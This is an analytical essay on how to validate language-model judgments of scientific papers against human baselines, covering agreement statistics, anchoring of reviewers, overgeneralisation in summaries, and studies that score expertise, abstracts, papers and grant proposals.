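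Overall figures can also hide a model's failures on clear cases. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used Claude 3 Sonnet to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On one dataset, alpha was 0.70 among the humans and 0.72 between the human majority label and the model's majority label, which suggests equal skill. But on the 58% of items where all five humans agreed, the model's alpha was only 0.83. On the most disputed 16%, it was 0.37, against 0.04 among the humans. The disputed items had lowered the overall human figure far more than the model's. Even random labels can seem to perform reasonably well on such items, because a random choice between two humans' conflicting labels always matches one of them.

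The comparison on the undisputed items is unfair to the model, because the human alpha of 1.00 results from selecting items on which those same humans agreed. A later study by several of the same researchers fixes this with separate groups of humans. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, took 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled and compared the majority label with those of three other radiologists and several models, including Google's Gemini 3. For whether an X-ray shows a medical device, the results were:

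| Agreement among the five radiologists | X-rays | Other radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 50 | 67% | 62% |
| Four of five | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| All five | 345 | 98% | 72% |

The model scored within five points of the specialists on the disputed X-rays, but the gap was 26 points on the clear cases, so a test set made up only of disputed X-rays would have hidden most of the difference. Newer models may do better than Gemini 3, but a test set of disputed cases can hide such a gap for any model. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of human agreement, which requires at least three human labels per item.

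They also respond to the simulations by Richie and colleagues, arguing that when experts choose the majority label only 60% of the time, any classifier's expected accuracy is about 60%, and a model may score higher by chance. Chance can explain a single result on 100 items, but not an average lead over 100 repetitions. The 60% figure also describes a rater who answers as inconsistently as the experts do. If each of five experts says yes to a certain kind of item with probability 0.6, a model that always says yes matches their majority 68% of the time, while a sixth expert matches it 54% of the time. A model can therefore reliably outperform an expert on disputed items, although 68% is still a poor score.

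### What the human baseline tells a researcher

The baseline measures the random error in a single human label, which helps in planning how many raters to use. If two raters correlate at 0.35, the Spearman-Brown formula gives eight as the number of raters whose labels must be averaged to reach a reliability of 0.8. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to collecting word ratings from people and models, explains that at this reliability a model can correlate with the average at up to 0.89, while a second team's human ratings are unlikely to exceed 0.8.

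Human agreement also helps in interpreting a model's score. Suppose a model correlates with single human raters at 0.45 when they correlate with one another at 0.35. With independent errors, the model's correlation with the underlying value is 0.45 / 0.59 = 0.76, which is better than one human's 0.59 but still well below 1. If its correlation with single raters were above the ceiling of 0.59, the cause could be chance or a problem with the assumptions or data, such as the model sharing the humans' errors or someone tuning the prompt on the test labels. With 100 papers, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.35 runs from about 0.17 to 0.51, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.71.

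A low human baseline is mainly a reason to examine the labels. A clearer codebook may raise agreement, as it did for Nakamura and colleagues, but no model can recover information that a paper leaves out. Boguslav and Cohen found that systems generally scored higher on tasks where humans agreed more, with a rank correlation of 0.51 across all the systems examined. But a model that reaches the baseline could still improve, and a model can score below it without being less accurate than the humans.

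## Human review of model outputs: the core idea of a paper

A human baseline for a paper's core idea requires a way to tell whether two people's summaries match, which is much harder than comparing category labels. Here are three summaries of an imaginary paper:

1. Pruning half of the training data preserves accuracy.
2. Pruning half of the training data reduces accuracy.
3. Models perform equally well when they see only a carefully chosen 50% subset.

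The first and third summaries make the same claim in different words. The first and second share seven of their eight words but contradict each other. Percent agreement is zero for every pair because no two texts are identical. Kappa doesn't help either, because nobody can list all possible summaries and work out how often two raters would write the same one by chance.

### Ways to compare two summaries

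The simplest method is to count shared words. Word-level F1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. It is 14/16 = 0.88 for the contradictory pair and 0 for the pair that agrees. Real summaries of the same paper rarely score zero because they use its technical terms, but a summary that reverses the main claim uses those terms too.

Embeddings handle paraphrase better. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and researchers compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is at most 1. But two texts can have a high similarity just because they share a subject. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, showed models the titles and abstracts of the work that led up to a published paper and asked for a new research idea.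 The ideas from one small model, Qwen3-8B, had a cosine similarity of 0.72 with the published ones, and those from DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 0.78, although neither model was summarising the published paper. A similarity of 0.78 between two summaries would therefore be weak evidence that they describe the same idea.

A language model can also judge whether the two summaries match. It can detect a reversed claim, but some judges are stricter than others. Jansen (2026), in *The Scientific Contribution Graph*, used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, to extract 6 million contributions from 655,000 papers and link them to the earlier contributions they build on. Two stronger models checked 250 of these links with the same prompt. GPT-5.5 rejected 4.4% and Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 12.0%, but only about 3% were rejected by both. If the links that Sonnet marked as uncertain count as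 accepted, the kappa between the two judges is roughly 0.3. A judge may also misread a passage in the same way as the model that summarised it, and so approve the mistake.

The most direct method is to have experts in the field judge how closely the ideas match. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), raters scored how closely a model's extractions matched their own earlier answers. This takes expert time for every pair of texts, and the experts must decide how much difference in detail or emphasis to allow.

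In many studies, people judge only whether a text is accurate. For *COGTRL* (2026), human raters wrote out each paper's goal, the obstacles it addressed and the steps of its method. The study reports a weighted kappa of 0.67 for accuracy ratings on a three-point scale. The raters therefore largely agreed on how accurate a given text was, but they might still have written quite different texts themselves.

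### Testing the measures against experts: IDEAlign

Since every automatic measure can fail, researchers need to know which one comes closest to expert judgment. In *IDEAlign*, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026) collected that judgment with an odd-one-out task. An expert reads three annotations (short free-text interpretations of the same kind of material) and picks the one whose idea differs most from the other two. The expert doesn't have to rate similarity with a number, which people do inconsistently, and each choice yields two comparisons. If C is the odd one out, then A and B are closer to each other than either is to C.

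A similarity measure can make the same choice by scoring all three pairs, finding the most similar pair and picking the remaining text. How often it picks the same text as the expert shows how well it tracks expert judgment. Random picks would match a third of the time. For the three summaries above, an expert would pick the second because it contradicts the others. Word overlap would pair the first with the second and wrongly pick the third.

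Nam and colleagues tested text embeddings, topic models and language models as judges on two sets of educational data, one about interpreting students' mathematical reasoning and one about giving feedback. Most measures missed the differences that mattered to the experts. Language models outperformed the other methods by 11–18% but still fell short of the experts. Nam and colleagues recommend using language models to decide which annotations need human review, not to replace that review.

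The procedure would work equally well for research papers, but the figures may not carry over, and only a test on papers can show whether they do. Summaries of one paper share more vocabulary than interpretations of a student's reasoning, so word overlap and embeddings are probably even less useful. But a judge may find papers easier, because a paper usually states its contribution, while a student's reasoning has to be inferred.

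Odd-one-out choices could also show directly whether a model's summaries differ from human ones. Two people and a model would each summarise the same paper, and an expert who doesn't know who wrote what would pick the odd one out. If the model's summaries are no more unusual than the human ones, the expert will pick them about a third of the time. That is about 30 picks in 90 papers, and anything from 21 to 39 would be compatible with chance. The summaries would first need a common style and length, or the expert might recognise the model by its phrasing. The test would measure only similarity, not accuracy, since two human summaries can share a mistake that the model avoided.

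### Checking a summary against the full text

Jie and colleagues used a simpler check for the core ideas that DeepSeek-R1 extracted from conference submissions. They compared the model's ideas and skill descriptions for about 30 randomly chosen papers with the full texts. They report that the texts supported all the core expertise the model had named, but they give no error count for the ideas. For the numerical skill ratings, they had two experts independently rate a separate set of papers.

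Comparing a summary with the full text can reveal false statements, such as a claim that the paper used a method it didn't. The comparison provides no human baseline, because nobody wrote a summary without the model. A person might have chosen a different central problem or main advance. The reviewers could have found every sentence accurate without asking whether they would have written something similar.

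Thirty papers are also too few to rule out a substantial error rate. Even if the reviewers had found no errors in 30 summaries, the 95% upper limit on the true error rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%. Across all 25,889 submissions, a rate that high would mean about 2,500 faulty summaries. To bring the limit below 1%, the reviewers would need to check 299 summaries and find no errors.

The published examples show another kind of failure. The prompt specifies three sentences, but three of the five examples have one sentence and the other two have two. Jie and colleagues also wanted ideas without experimental outcomes, because they were trying to predict a paper's reception before anyone had done the work. The prompt doesn't include this requirement, and the summary of a paper on Gated Delta Networks refers to "improved performance in language modeling and retrieval tasks". Another summary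 says the researchers confirmed their result empirically. Both statements reveal something about how the experiments turned out, but they may be accurate, so a reviewer who looks only for false claims would pass them.

### Claims that become too broad

A summary can also make a claim broader than the paper does. Suppose a paper reports that a method improved accuracy on three English datasets, and the summary says that the method improves accuracy. The present tense and the missing datasets turn a result about particular experiments into a general rule. A reviewer may easily overlook this, because the paper does contain evidence for the narrower claim.

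*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) sets out two ways to count overgeneralisations, both using the original text as the standard. Each text's conclusion is either generalised or restricted. A specific overgeneralisation occurs when a model's summary turns a restricted conclusion into a generalised one. An overall overgeneralisation occurs when more summaries than originals contain generalised conclusions.

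The totals can conceal many individual errors. Suppose that 30 of 100 papers have generalised conclusions and 40 of the 100 summaries do, an excess of 10. If the model also narrowed the conclusions of 8 of those 30 papers, then only 22 of the 40 generalised summaries match their originals, and the other 18 generalise conclusions that were specific in the paper. A researcher estimating how often a field makes general claims would be off by 10 percentage points, while one looking up individual papers would find 18 summaries that overgeneralise.

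Both counts judge a summary against the original text, so a model that faithfully repeats a paper's exaggerated conclusion is not counted as making an error. This is usually the right standard for a core idea, because the aim is to record what the paper proposes. Leaving out results also removes many opportunities to overgeneralise, but a summary can still overstate where a method applies. Reviewers are more likely to catch this if they separately check which data, models or people the paper studied.

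### Reviewers who see the model's answer first

Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model from March 2026, assign two labels to each idea so that they didn't have to compare free text. One describes the opportunity behind the idea, such as a contradiction in earlier findings or a shortage of evidence. The other describes the type of method, such as a formal derivation or a new system. Each label has seven possible values. The model also gave each idea three scores from 0 to 3, for how superficially it combines earlier work, how precisely it identifies a bottleneck and how generic it sounds.

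Two of the authors then audited 150 items. The average kappa between the model and each author was 0.84 for the opportunity, 0.81 for the method and 0.93 for the three scores taken together. The audit instructions in the paper's appendix show that both authors saw the model's labels and scores and judged whether these were acceptable under the codebook. They worked separately, but their judgments were not independent of the model, which the paper's introduction describes as "validated against independent human judgments".

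This can raise agreement in two ways. First, judging whether a label is acceptable is easier than choosing the best one. Many ideas fit more than one category, and the codebook lets the model give a secondary label. A reviewer who would have chosen "evidence gap" may reasonably accept "explanation gap". Second, the model's answer can act as an anchor, pulling the reviewer's judgment towards it. The reviewer reads the idea with a label already in mind, notices the parts that support it and may never consider the alternatives.

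Seeing the model's label can raise agreement substantially. Suppose a reviewer who hasn't seen the model's label would choose the same one for 70% of ideas. With seven equally common labels, kappa would be 0.65. If the reviewer sees the model's label and accepts it in half of the remaining cases, agreement rises to 85% and kappa to about 0.83. Chen and colleagues report similar values for the two labels, so their figures are compatible with much lower agreement between independent raters.

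The kappa for the scores is even harder to interpret. Judging how generic an idea sounds seems at least as subjective as choosing a category, yet agreement was highest on the scores. If two independent raters matched on each of the three scores 80% of the time, and their mismatches were unrelated across the three scores, they would match on all three for only 51% of ideas. But reviewers who see a complete set of scores can accept it if nothing looks clearly wrong.

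The audit has two further limits. Chen and colleagues had refined their categories on the same 150 papers, so agreement on new papers might be lower. The reviewers also saw only the idea's motivation and method and the titles of earlier work. The motivation and method had been extracted from the paper with the help of a language model, and if that step misrepresented the paper, the reviewers could approve a label that fitted the summary but not the paper. The kappas therefore don't measure the accuracy of the extraction step, which Jie and colleagues tried to check.

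The paper doesn't report the two authors' agreement with each other. It would not have been a proper human baseline, because both authors started from the same suggested labels, which would have brought their answers closer together. A better design would have raters list every label they consider acceptable before they see the model's. Researchers could then count how often the model's label is on the list, which allows for ambiguous ideas without anchoring the raters.

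Anchoring can also make reviewers overlook what a model left out. For *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected the sentences in which papers state their contributions, and a human made the final selection. A reviewer can easily choose between two different selections, but will find a sentence that both models missed only by rereading the paper.

In *SciPaths* (2026), experts broke a paper down into the earlier advances that had made it possible. In a pilot, two of them worked without a language model. As a safeguard, the others wrote their own version before using a model to look for omissions or improve the wording. Average agreement between pairs of experts on these advances ranged from 69.3% to 78.1%, which the researchers considered similar across pairs. This suggests that the models didn't push the experts strongly towards the same answers, though such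 a small pilot could miss a moderate effect. If the first drafts were kept, researchers could test this more directly by comparing agreement before and after the experts consulted the model.

### Contributions listed by experts and by a model

Jansen compared the contributions that people and a model listed for the same papers. An expert, who had also designed the system, listed 163 contributions in 25 papers, while GPT-OSS-120B listed 226. Jansen allowed one item to match several, because one rater may describe a dataset and its analysis as a single contribution where another lists two. A second expert, who was paid and had no part in the project, repeated the exercise on papers they chose.

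| Result of the matching | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Direct match | 99 | 78 |
| Model split the expert's contribution into finer ones | 50 | 71 |
| Model merged several of the expert's contributions | 23 | 14 |
| Valid contribution that only the model listed | 64 | 89 |
| Contribution that only the expert listed | 22 | 15 |
| Total | 258 | 267 |

Jansen reports that the model recovered 91% of the first expert's contributions and 94% of the second's. These percentages are somewhat too high because the totals they are based on include contributions that only the model listed. The model missed 22 of the 163 contributions on the first expert's list, so it recovered about 87%. For the second expert, excluding the contributions that only the model listed lowers the share recovered from 94% to at most 92%.

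The extra contributions the model listed are harder to assess. Most were secondary points, such as follow-up experiments, that the first expert had left out. Both experts judged whether these items were valid after seeing them, so their judgments have the same weakness as the audit by Chen and colleagues. The experts' own lists are better evidence, and they suggest that this 2025 open-weight model found most of what a specialist would list.

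Jansen doesn't report how well the two experts agreed on the nine papers they had in common, so it is still unknown how a second specialist would have done. In *SciPaths*, experts agreed on 74.1% of the advances behind a paper on average, which shows that specialists don't produce identical lists. That figure can't serve as a baseline for the model's 87%, because the task and the matching rules were different. Matching the two experts' lists for the nine shared papers by Jansen's rules would give a fairer comparison, though a very imprecise one.

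Finding a paper's contributions is also easier than choosing the central one. Jansen's system extracts about nine per paper, while computer science papers list an average of 3.2 main contributions in their introductions. A list of nine is likely to include whichever one an expert considers most important. A three-sentence core idea has room for far fewer, and a model could recover nearly everything on an expert's list but still build its summary around a minor contribution.

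Ebrahimi, Shetiya and Asudeh (2026), in *From Citations to Contributions*, come closer to measuring this choice. They divide a paper's importance among its sections, with shares that add up to 1, and compare the shares given by people and by models for 50 papers. Rank correlations show whether people and models put the sections in the same order, and the summed differences show how far apart their shares are. Ebrahimi and colleagues found strong agreement between people and two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B. For a core idea, this method would show whether a model places the main contribution in the same section as a human reader does, but both could give most of the importance to the methods section and still describe the method differently.

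## Independent ratings of the same papers: author expertise and quality

Jie and colleagues tested the skill levels that a model assigned to author groups by having experts and models rate the same papers independently, which gave the study a proper human baseline. The model's ratings correlated more strongly with each expert's than the two experts' ratings did with each other. Studies of grant applicants' competence and of the quality of abstracts, papers and proposals have had more mixed results.

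### Two experts and four models

Two machine-learning experts independently rated the author groups of 30 randomly chosen manuscripts on mathematical derivation, theoretical analysis, model design, data collection and experimental design. The scale ran from 1 (low) to 4 (very high). Four models released in 2025 rated the same groups. The correlations were:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 |
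|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 2 | 0.350 | | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.582 | 0.387 | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.537 | 0.325 | 0.648 | | |
| Gemini 3 | 0.613 | 0.473 | 0.598 | 0.614 | |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.559 | 0.405 | 0.631 | 0.696 | 0.707 |

Jie and colleagues conclude that the models' assessments can be at least as consistent as human judgment, and that the ratings are reliable enough to help predict how reviewers will receive a paper.

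Seven of the eight correlations between a model and an expert are above the human baseline of 0.35, the correlation between the two experts, but the size of the lead depends on the expert. The models' correlations with expert 1 ranged from 0.54 to 0.61, while those with expert 2 ranged from 0.33 to 0.47, with an average of 0.40. Expert 2 may have been less careful, or may have had a different idea of what "high" means. The prompt for the models doesn't define the four levels, and the paper doesn't mention a codebook for the experts. With clear definitions, the human baseline might well have been higher.

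Jie and colleagues don't say whether the correlations are Pearson's or Spearman's. The two are usually close on a four-level scale, but neither would show whether the model's ratings were consistently higher or lower than the experts'. In the five profiles printed in the paper, DeepSeek-R1 gave 25 ratings for these skills: 5 "very high", 14 "high", 6 "medium" and none "low". If the experts used the whole scale, the model's ratings could have been a level too high throughout without affecting the correlations in the table.

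The table also has only one figure per pair of raters, presumably because the researchers pooled the ratings for all five skills. Pooling can raise a correlation. Suppose both raters think that machine-learning researchers are generally better at experimental design than at data collection. Their pooled ratings will then correlate even if they disagree completely about which groups are better at either. If the two raters give each skill the same average level, the pooled correlation is

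r = b + (1 − b)w

where b is the share of each rater's variance that comes from differences between skills, and w is the correlation within a skill. With b at 0.2, a pooled correlation of 0.35 would mean that the experts correlated at only 0.19 on which groups were stronger. The printed profiles suggest that such differences exist, since DeepSeek-R1 rated experimental design "high" in all five and data collection "medium" in four. Separate correlations for each skill would settle the matter.

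### Sampling error in the human baseline

With only 30 papers, the baseline itself is very uncertain. The usual way to calculate an interval for a correlation is to transform it to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), and then to transform the ends of the interval back. For r = 0.35, z is 0.365. If all 150 ratings count as independent, the margin is 1.96/√147 = 0.162, and the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.20 to 0.48. If only the 30 papers count as independent, the margin is 1.96/√27 = 0.377, and the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.63.

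The five ratings of one group are only partly independent, because a rater who finds a paper impressive may raise several of them at once. The right interval therefore lies between the one that treats the ratings as independent and the wider one that treats them as duplicates. The wider interval is compatible both with experts who don't agree at all and with experts who agree about as well as the models do.

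The models' lead is also uncertain. Williams's test compares two correlations that share a rater, here Gemini 3 with expert 1 (0.61) and expert 2 with expert 1 (0.35). A gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance with 150 independent ratings (p < 0.001), but it would not be unusual with 30 (p = 0.11). When expert 2 is the standard, Gemini 3's lead over expert 1 has a p-value of 0.06 with 150 ratings and 0.42 with 30.

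Measuring a baseline of 0.35 to within ±0.10 would take about 300 papers. Two experts also make only one pair, and adding papers would not change that. If expert 2 is unusual, the baseline reflects that expert more than experts in general. A third expert would make three pairs and show whether one expert rates differently from the other two.

### One shared factor

The table also contains enough information to estimate how reliable each rater was, if one assumes that all six responded to a single common factor and otherwise made independent errors. The correlation between two raters is then the product of their correlations with the factor. Write g for Gemini 3's correlation with it, and e₁ and e₂ for those of the experts:

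g × e₁ = 0.613

g × e₂ = 0.473

e₁ × e₂ = 0.350

Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third gives g² = 0.828, so g is 0.91. The experts' figures are then 0.67 and 0.52. The same calculation gives 0.80 for both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By these estimates, every model followed the common factor more closely than either expert did.

Under the square-root rule for two equally reliable experts, the ceiling would be √0.35 = 0.59, but Gemini 3 exceeded this with expert 1. The one-factor model resolves this with a separate ceiling for each expert, 0.67 for expert 1 and 0.52 for expert 2. Gemini 3 reached 91% of each ceiling.

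None of these estimates uses the correlations between models, so those can serve as a test:

| Pair of models | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
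| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The observed and predicted correlations for single pairs differ by as much as 0.13, which is well within sampling error for 30 papers, but their averages match. If the models had agreed with one another for reasons that the experts didn't share, such as similar training data, the observed correlations would have been higher than predicted.

But the match depends heavily on the uncertain figure of 0.35. If the experts' true correlation were 0.48 and the other figures stayed the same, the predicted average would fall to 0.47, and the models would seem to share a good deal that the experts lacked. If the experts' correlation were below 0.29, Gemini 3's correlation with the factor would have to be above 1, which is impossible. The one-factor model fits the table, but other statistical models might fit it too.

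### What the shared factor could be

The factor reflects whatever all six readers picked up from the same manuscripts. This could be a surface cue rather than skill, and the calculation cannot distinguish between them.

The type of paper may explain why raters agree about expertise. DeepSeek-R1 rated the group behind a theoretical paper on deep networks "very high" in derivation and proof and "medium" in data collection. It rated a group that built a method for generating test questions "very high" in data collection and "medium" in theory. These levels describe what each project required. A paper full of proofs contains almost no evidence about whether its authors could collect data well, so "medium" may only mean that the rater lacked evidence. Raters who base their ratings on the type of paper will agree well, but their ratings will be of little use to someone who wants to know what else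 the group could do.

The raters may also have known whether each paper had been accepted. Papers accepted at ICLR, one of the two conferences in the collection, carry their authors' names and a line at the top of the page saying the conference published them. Rejected submissions usually stay anonymous and are marked as under review. The paper doesn't mention removing these signs. Agreement among all six raters would rise if they gave higher levels to groups whose papers had been accepted or who came from a famous laboratory.

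Research on peer review shows that surface features matter to at least some raters. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) examined the gap between model and human scores for the same manuscripts. In four model configurations, the gap varied with title length and formula density, even after adjustment for other features. Models and people therefore respond differently to these features or to something correlated with them. A feature that sways both equally could produce a shared factor, but this method can't detect it because it leaves no gap.

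Jie and colleagues could test whether the ratings depend on the group of authors or on the paper. About 16,700 papers in their collection have a first author who also appears on another paper in the collection. If a model's ratings measure lasting skill, it should rate the same author similarly on two papers, even when one is theoretical and the other experimental. The ratings would never match perfectly, because co-authors change between papers, but if they matched no more closely than ratings of two unrelated authors, that would suggest they don't measure lasting skill.

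### The competence of grant applicants

*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) reports very different results from a comparison in which the human raters had information beyond the text. It used 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. Expert panels had scored each application from 0 to 4 on its research question, its methodology and the applicant's competence. Six open-weight models scored the same three things, five times per application. The panels considered the applicants' earlier achievements, while the models received only the proposal, without personal information.

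The models' correlations with the panels were weak but mostly positive for competence and for the other two criteria. For overall scores, the average correlation was 0.22 between a model and the panels and 0.34 between two models. Two panels had scored 26 of the applications, and their scores correlated at 0.62 (95% interval 0.32 to 0.81). Single experts would probably have agreed less than the panels did.

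The one-factor model does not fit these results. If the language models had shared only what they had in common with the panels, their scores would have correlated with one another at about 0.22² / 0.62 = 0.08, or 0.15 with the panels' correlation at the bottom of its interval. The observed correlation was 0.34, so the language models responded to something in the proposals that did not affect the panels in the same way. The language models also did about as well with only the title and summary as with the full proposal, and Sandström and Thelwall describe the scores as pattern-based guesses.

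The Swedish study suggests that its reviewers, who belonged to a small research community, may have drawn on background knowledge of the applicants that the models lacked. In the capability study, all the ratings were meant to come from the manuscripts. This difference supports the suspicion that the high agreement in the capability study partly reflects raters reading the same text. The comparison is imperfect because the Swedish study used smaller models and proposals that were three decades old.

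The Swedish scores also contain a known bias against women. In 1997, Wennerås and Wold showed that women in this competition had to be substantially more productive than men to receive comparable scores. A model that judged competence without this bias would therefore have agreed less with the panels.

### Scores for conference abstracts

Liu, Sezgin and Youngstrom (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks*, compared three models with 14 human reviewers on 160 abstracts from a research meeting at a children's hospital. Two randomly assigned reviewers scored each abstract on seven criteria from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged these into a composite score. The models used the same scoring guide, including a description of every level. The agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, was:

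| Criterion | Humans and ChatGPT-5 | Humans and Gemini 3 Pro | Humans and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Overall impression | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Clarity | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Objective | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Results | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Impact | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Potential to engage | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
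| Wider applicability | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

The models agreed most closely with the human raters on whether an abstract reports its results clearly, which a reader can check in the text. They agreed much less with the humans on impact and applicability, although they agreed well with one another on both.

Liu and colleagues report that the ICC among the human reviewers ranged from 0.151 to 0.553, depending on the criterion. This range is not directly comparable with the table, because the two sets of figures describe averages of different numbers of ratings. The human figures are for an average of two ratings. The study's power analysis assumes three ratings per abstract, so each figure for humans and a model apparently covers two humans plus the model, and therefore includes the humans' agreement with each other.

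This measure can be fairly high even when a model's ratings are useless. An ICC of 0.553 for an average of two ratings corresponds to 0.38 for a single rating. If a model gave random scores with the same average and spread as the humans' scores, only the two humans would agree beyond chance, and the average over the three pairs of raters would be 0.13. The ICC for all three ratings would still be 0.30, which is "fair" on the study's scale.

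A better baseline is the ICC that adding a third human would have produced. If that person were as consistent as the first two, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts that the human range would rise from 0.151–0.553 to 0.21–0.65. No model brought the ICC up to 0.65 on any criterion, so where the humans agreed most, adding a model produced a lower ICC than adding a third human would have. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 added, the ICC never fell below 0.31, which is higher than a third human would have produced where the first two agreed least.

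Part of this advantage comes from how the hospital divided the work. Each person scored between 1 and 28 abstracts, often outside their own field, and some were stricter than others, so an abstract's score depended partly on who read it. A model that scores all 160 abstracts can be too strict or lenient, but applies much the same standard to all of them.

The study also reports how much higher or lower the models scored than humans, which the capability study leaves out. On the composite score, ChatGPT-5 was on average 0.24 points above the human average and Gemini 3 Pro 0.42 points above, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 0.02 points below. Even for Claude, 95% of the differences on single abstracts lay between −1.13 and 1.08, so its score for a particular abstract could still be a full point away from the reviewers' average.

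The models received the abstracts in batches of ten so that they could compare them. They gave lower scores this way than when they saw one abstract at a time, and agreed better with the human reviewers.

### Scores for papers and proposals

For full papers, how well a model compares with human raters can depend on the type of correlation used. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 Pro with experts paid by The Unjournal, an open evaluation platform, to assess papers in economics and social science. The experts and the model gave each paper percentile scores on the same seven criteria. On overall quality, the experts' scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with each other across 37 papers (95% interval 0.13 to 0.66). GPT-5 Pro's scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the experts' average across 45 papers.

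That average combines 1.9 experts per paper. Klotzbücher and colleagues correct for this and arrive at 0.44 for the model and a single expert, almost the same as the human baseline. One can make the equivalent adjustment for each criterion by calculating how well one more expert would correlate with the average:

| Criterion | Expert with expert | One more expert with the average (expected) | GPT-5 Pro with the average |
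|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Claims and evidence | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Methods | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Advancing knowledge | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Logic and communication | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Global relevance | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.43 |

GPT-5 Pro did at least as well as another expert on everything except claims and evidence. Its largest leads were where the experts barely agreed, and those baselines are especially uncertain. With 37 papers, a correlation of 0.18 has an interval from about −0.15 to 0.47. On a seventh criterion, open science, the experts' correlation was slightly negative, so it can't serve as a baseline.

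GPT-5 Pro's result for overall quality is much worse with Pearson's correlation. The experts' ratings correlated at 0.57 with each other, so another expert's ratings should correlate with their average at about 0.63. GPT-5 Pro's correlated at 0.34. Extreme scores affect Pearson's correlation more than Spearman's, and GPT-5 Pro tended to give middling scores to papers that the experts rated very high or very low. It therefore ranked the papers about as well as an expert would, but was worse at showing how much the best and worst papers differed from the rest.

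The model's ratings also may not be independent of the human ones. The Unjournal publishes its evaluations, and Klotzbücher and colleagues can't rule out that the model's training data included discussions of these papers. They told the model to ignore what it knew about the papers' authors and publication history, but they can't guarantee that it did. Papers that The Unjournal evaluates after a model's training has ended would provide a cleaner test.

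The most precise human baseline comes from grant review. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,267 applications to two British funders. Reviewers' scores correlated with one another at 0.24 on average. The margin of error for that correlation is about ±0.04, compared with more than ±0.3 with 30 papers.

The best of six open-weight models was Gemma 3 27B, a small Google model from 2025 that could run inside the funders' secure system. Its scores, averaged over ten runs, correlated with single reviewers at 0.19 and were below the human baseline in all four funding rounds. The same scores correlated with the reviewers' average at 0.26, but comparing that figure with the human baseline of 0.24 would wrongly suggest that the model did better than a single reviewer. By the square-root rule, a single reviewer correlates with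 the reviewers' common view at about 0.49, and the model at 0.38. The model also had less information than the reviewers, since it received only two sections of each application and nothing on the team's ability to carry out the work.

The funding panel members' scores correlated with one another at 0.38, but with the model's at only 0.14. The panellists had seen the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, so 0.38 probably overstates how well they would have agreed independently. The panels also scored only applications that had passed a first selection, which usually makes agreement harder.

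Differences in scoring level persist in newer and larger models. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with human reviewers on 300 ICLR submissions. The models broadly agreed with the conference's decisions, but each provider's model had its own scoring bias. A third of the submissions had been selected for talks, a third for posters, and a third had been rejected. Talks are a small minority at ICLR, so this sample contains a far larger share of outstanding papers than usual. Raters agree more easily on such a varied set, and the result may not hold for the many borderline papers.

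In *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, giving the models information about past scores and telling them to score lower brought their average closer to the human average but reduced the rank correlation. That prompt would therefore be worse for selecting the best papers.

### Attributes that authors can confirm

Authors could confirm some of the model's claims, including its estimates of the computing equipment, money and working time behind each paper. These estimates seem rough, judging by the five printed profiles. The estimated cost is $10,000 in three of them and $50,000 in the other two. One of the $10,000 projects used four ordinary processors, and another used five graphics processors for two weeks. Asking authors about even a hundred papers could show how far off such estimates are, but Jie and colleagues report no such check.

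Career stage would be easier to test, since the researchers already have the authors' positions from their OpenReview profiles. They could hide the profiles, ask a model to guess the first author's position from the paper, and count the errors. They would need to compare the result with that of a rater who always gives the same answer, such as "doctoral student". In the five printed profiles, the first person listed is a master's student, an assistant professor, a doctoral student, a research scientist and a full professor, so that answer would have been right once.

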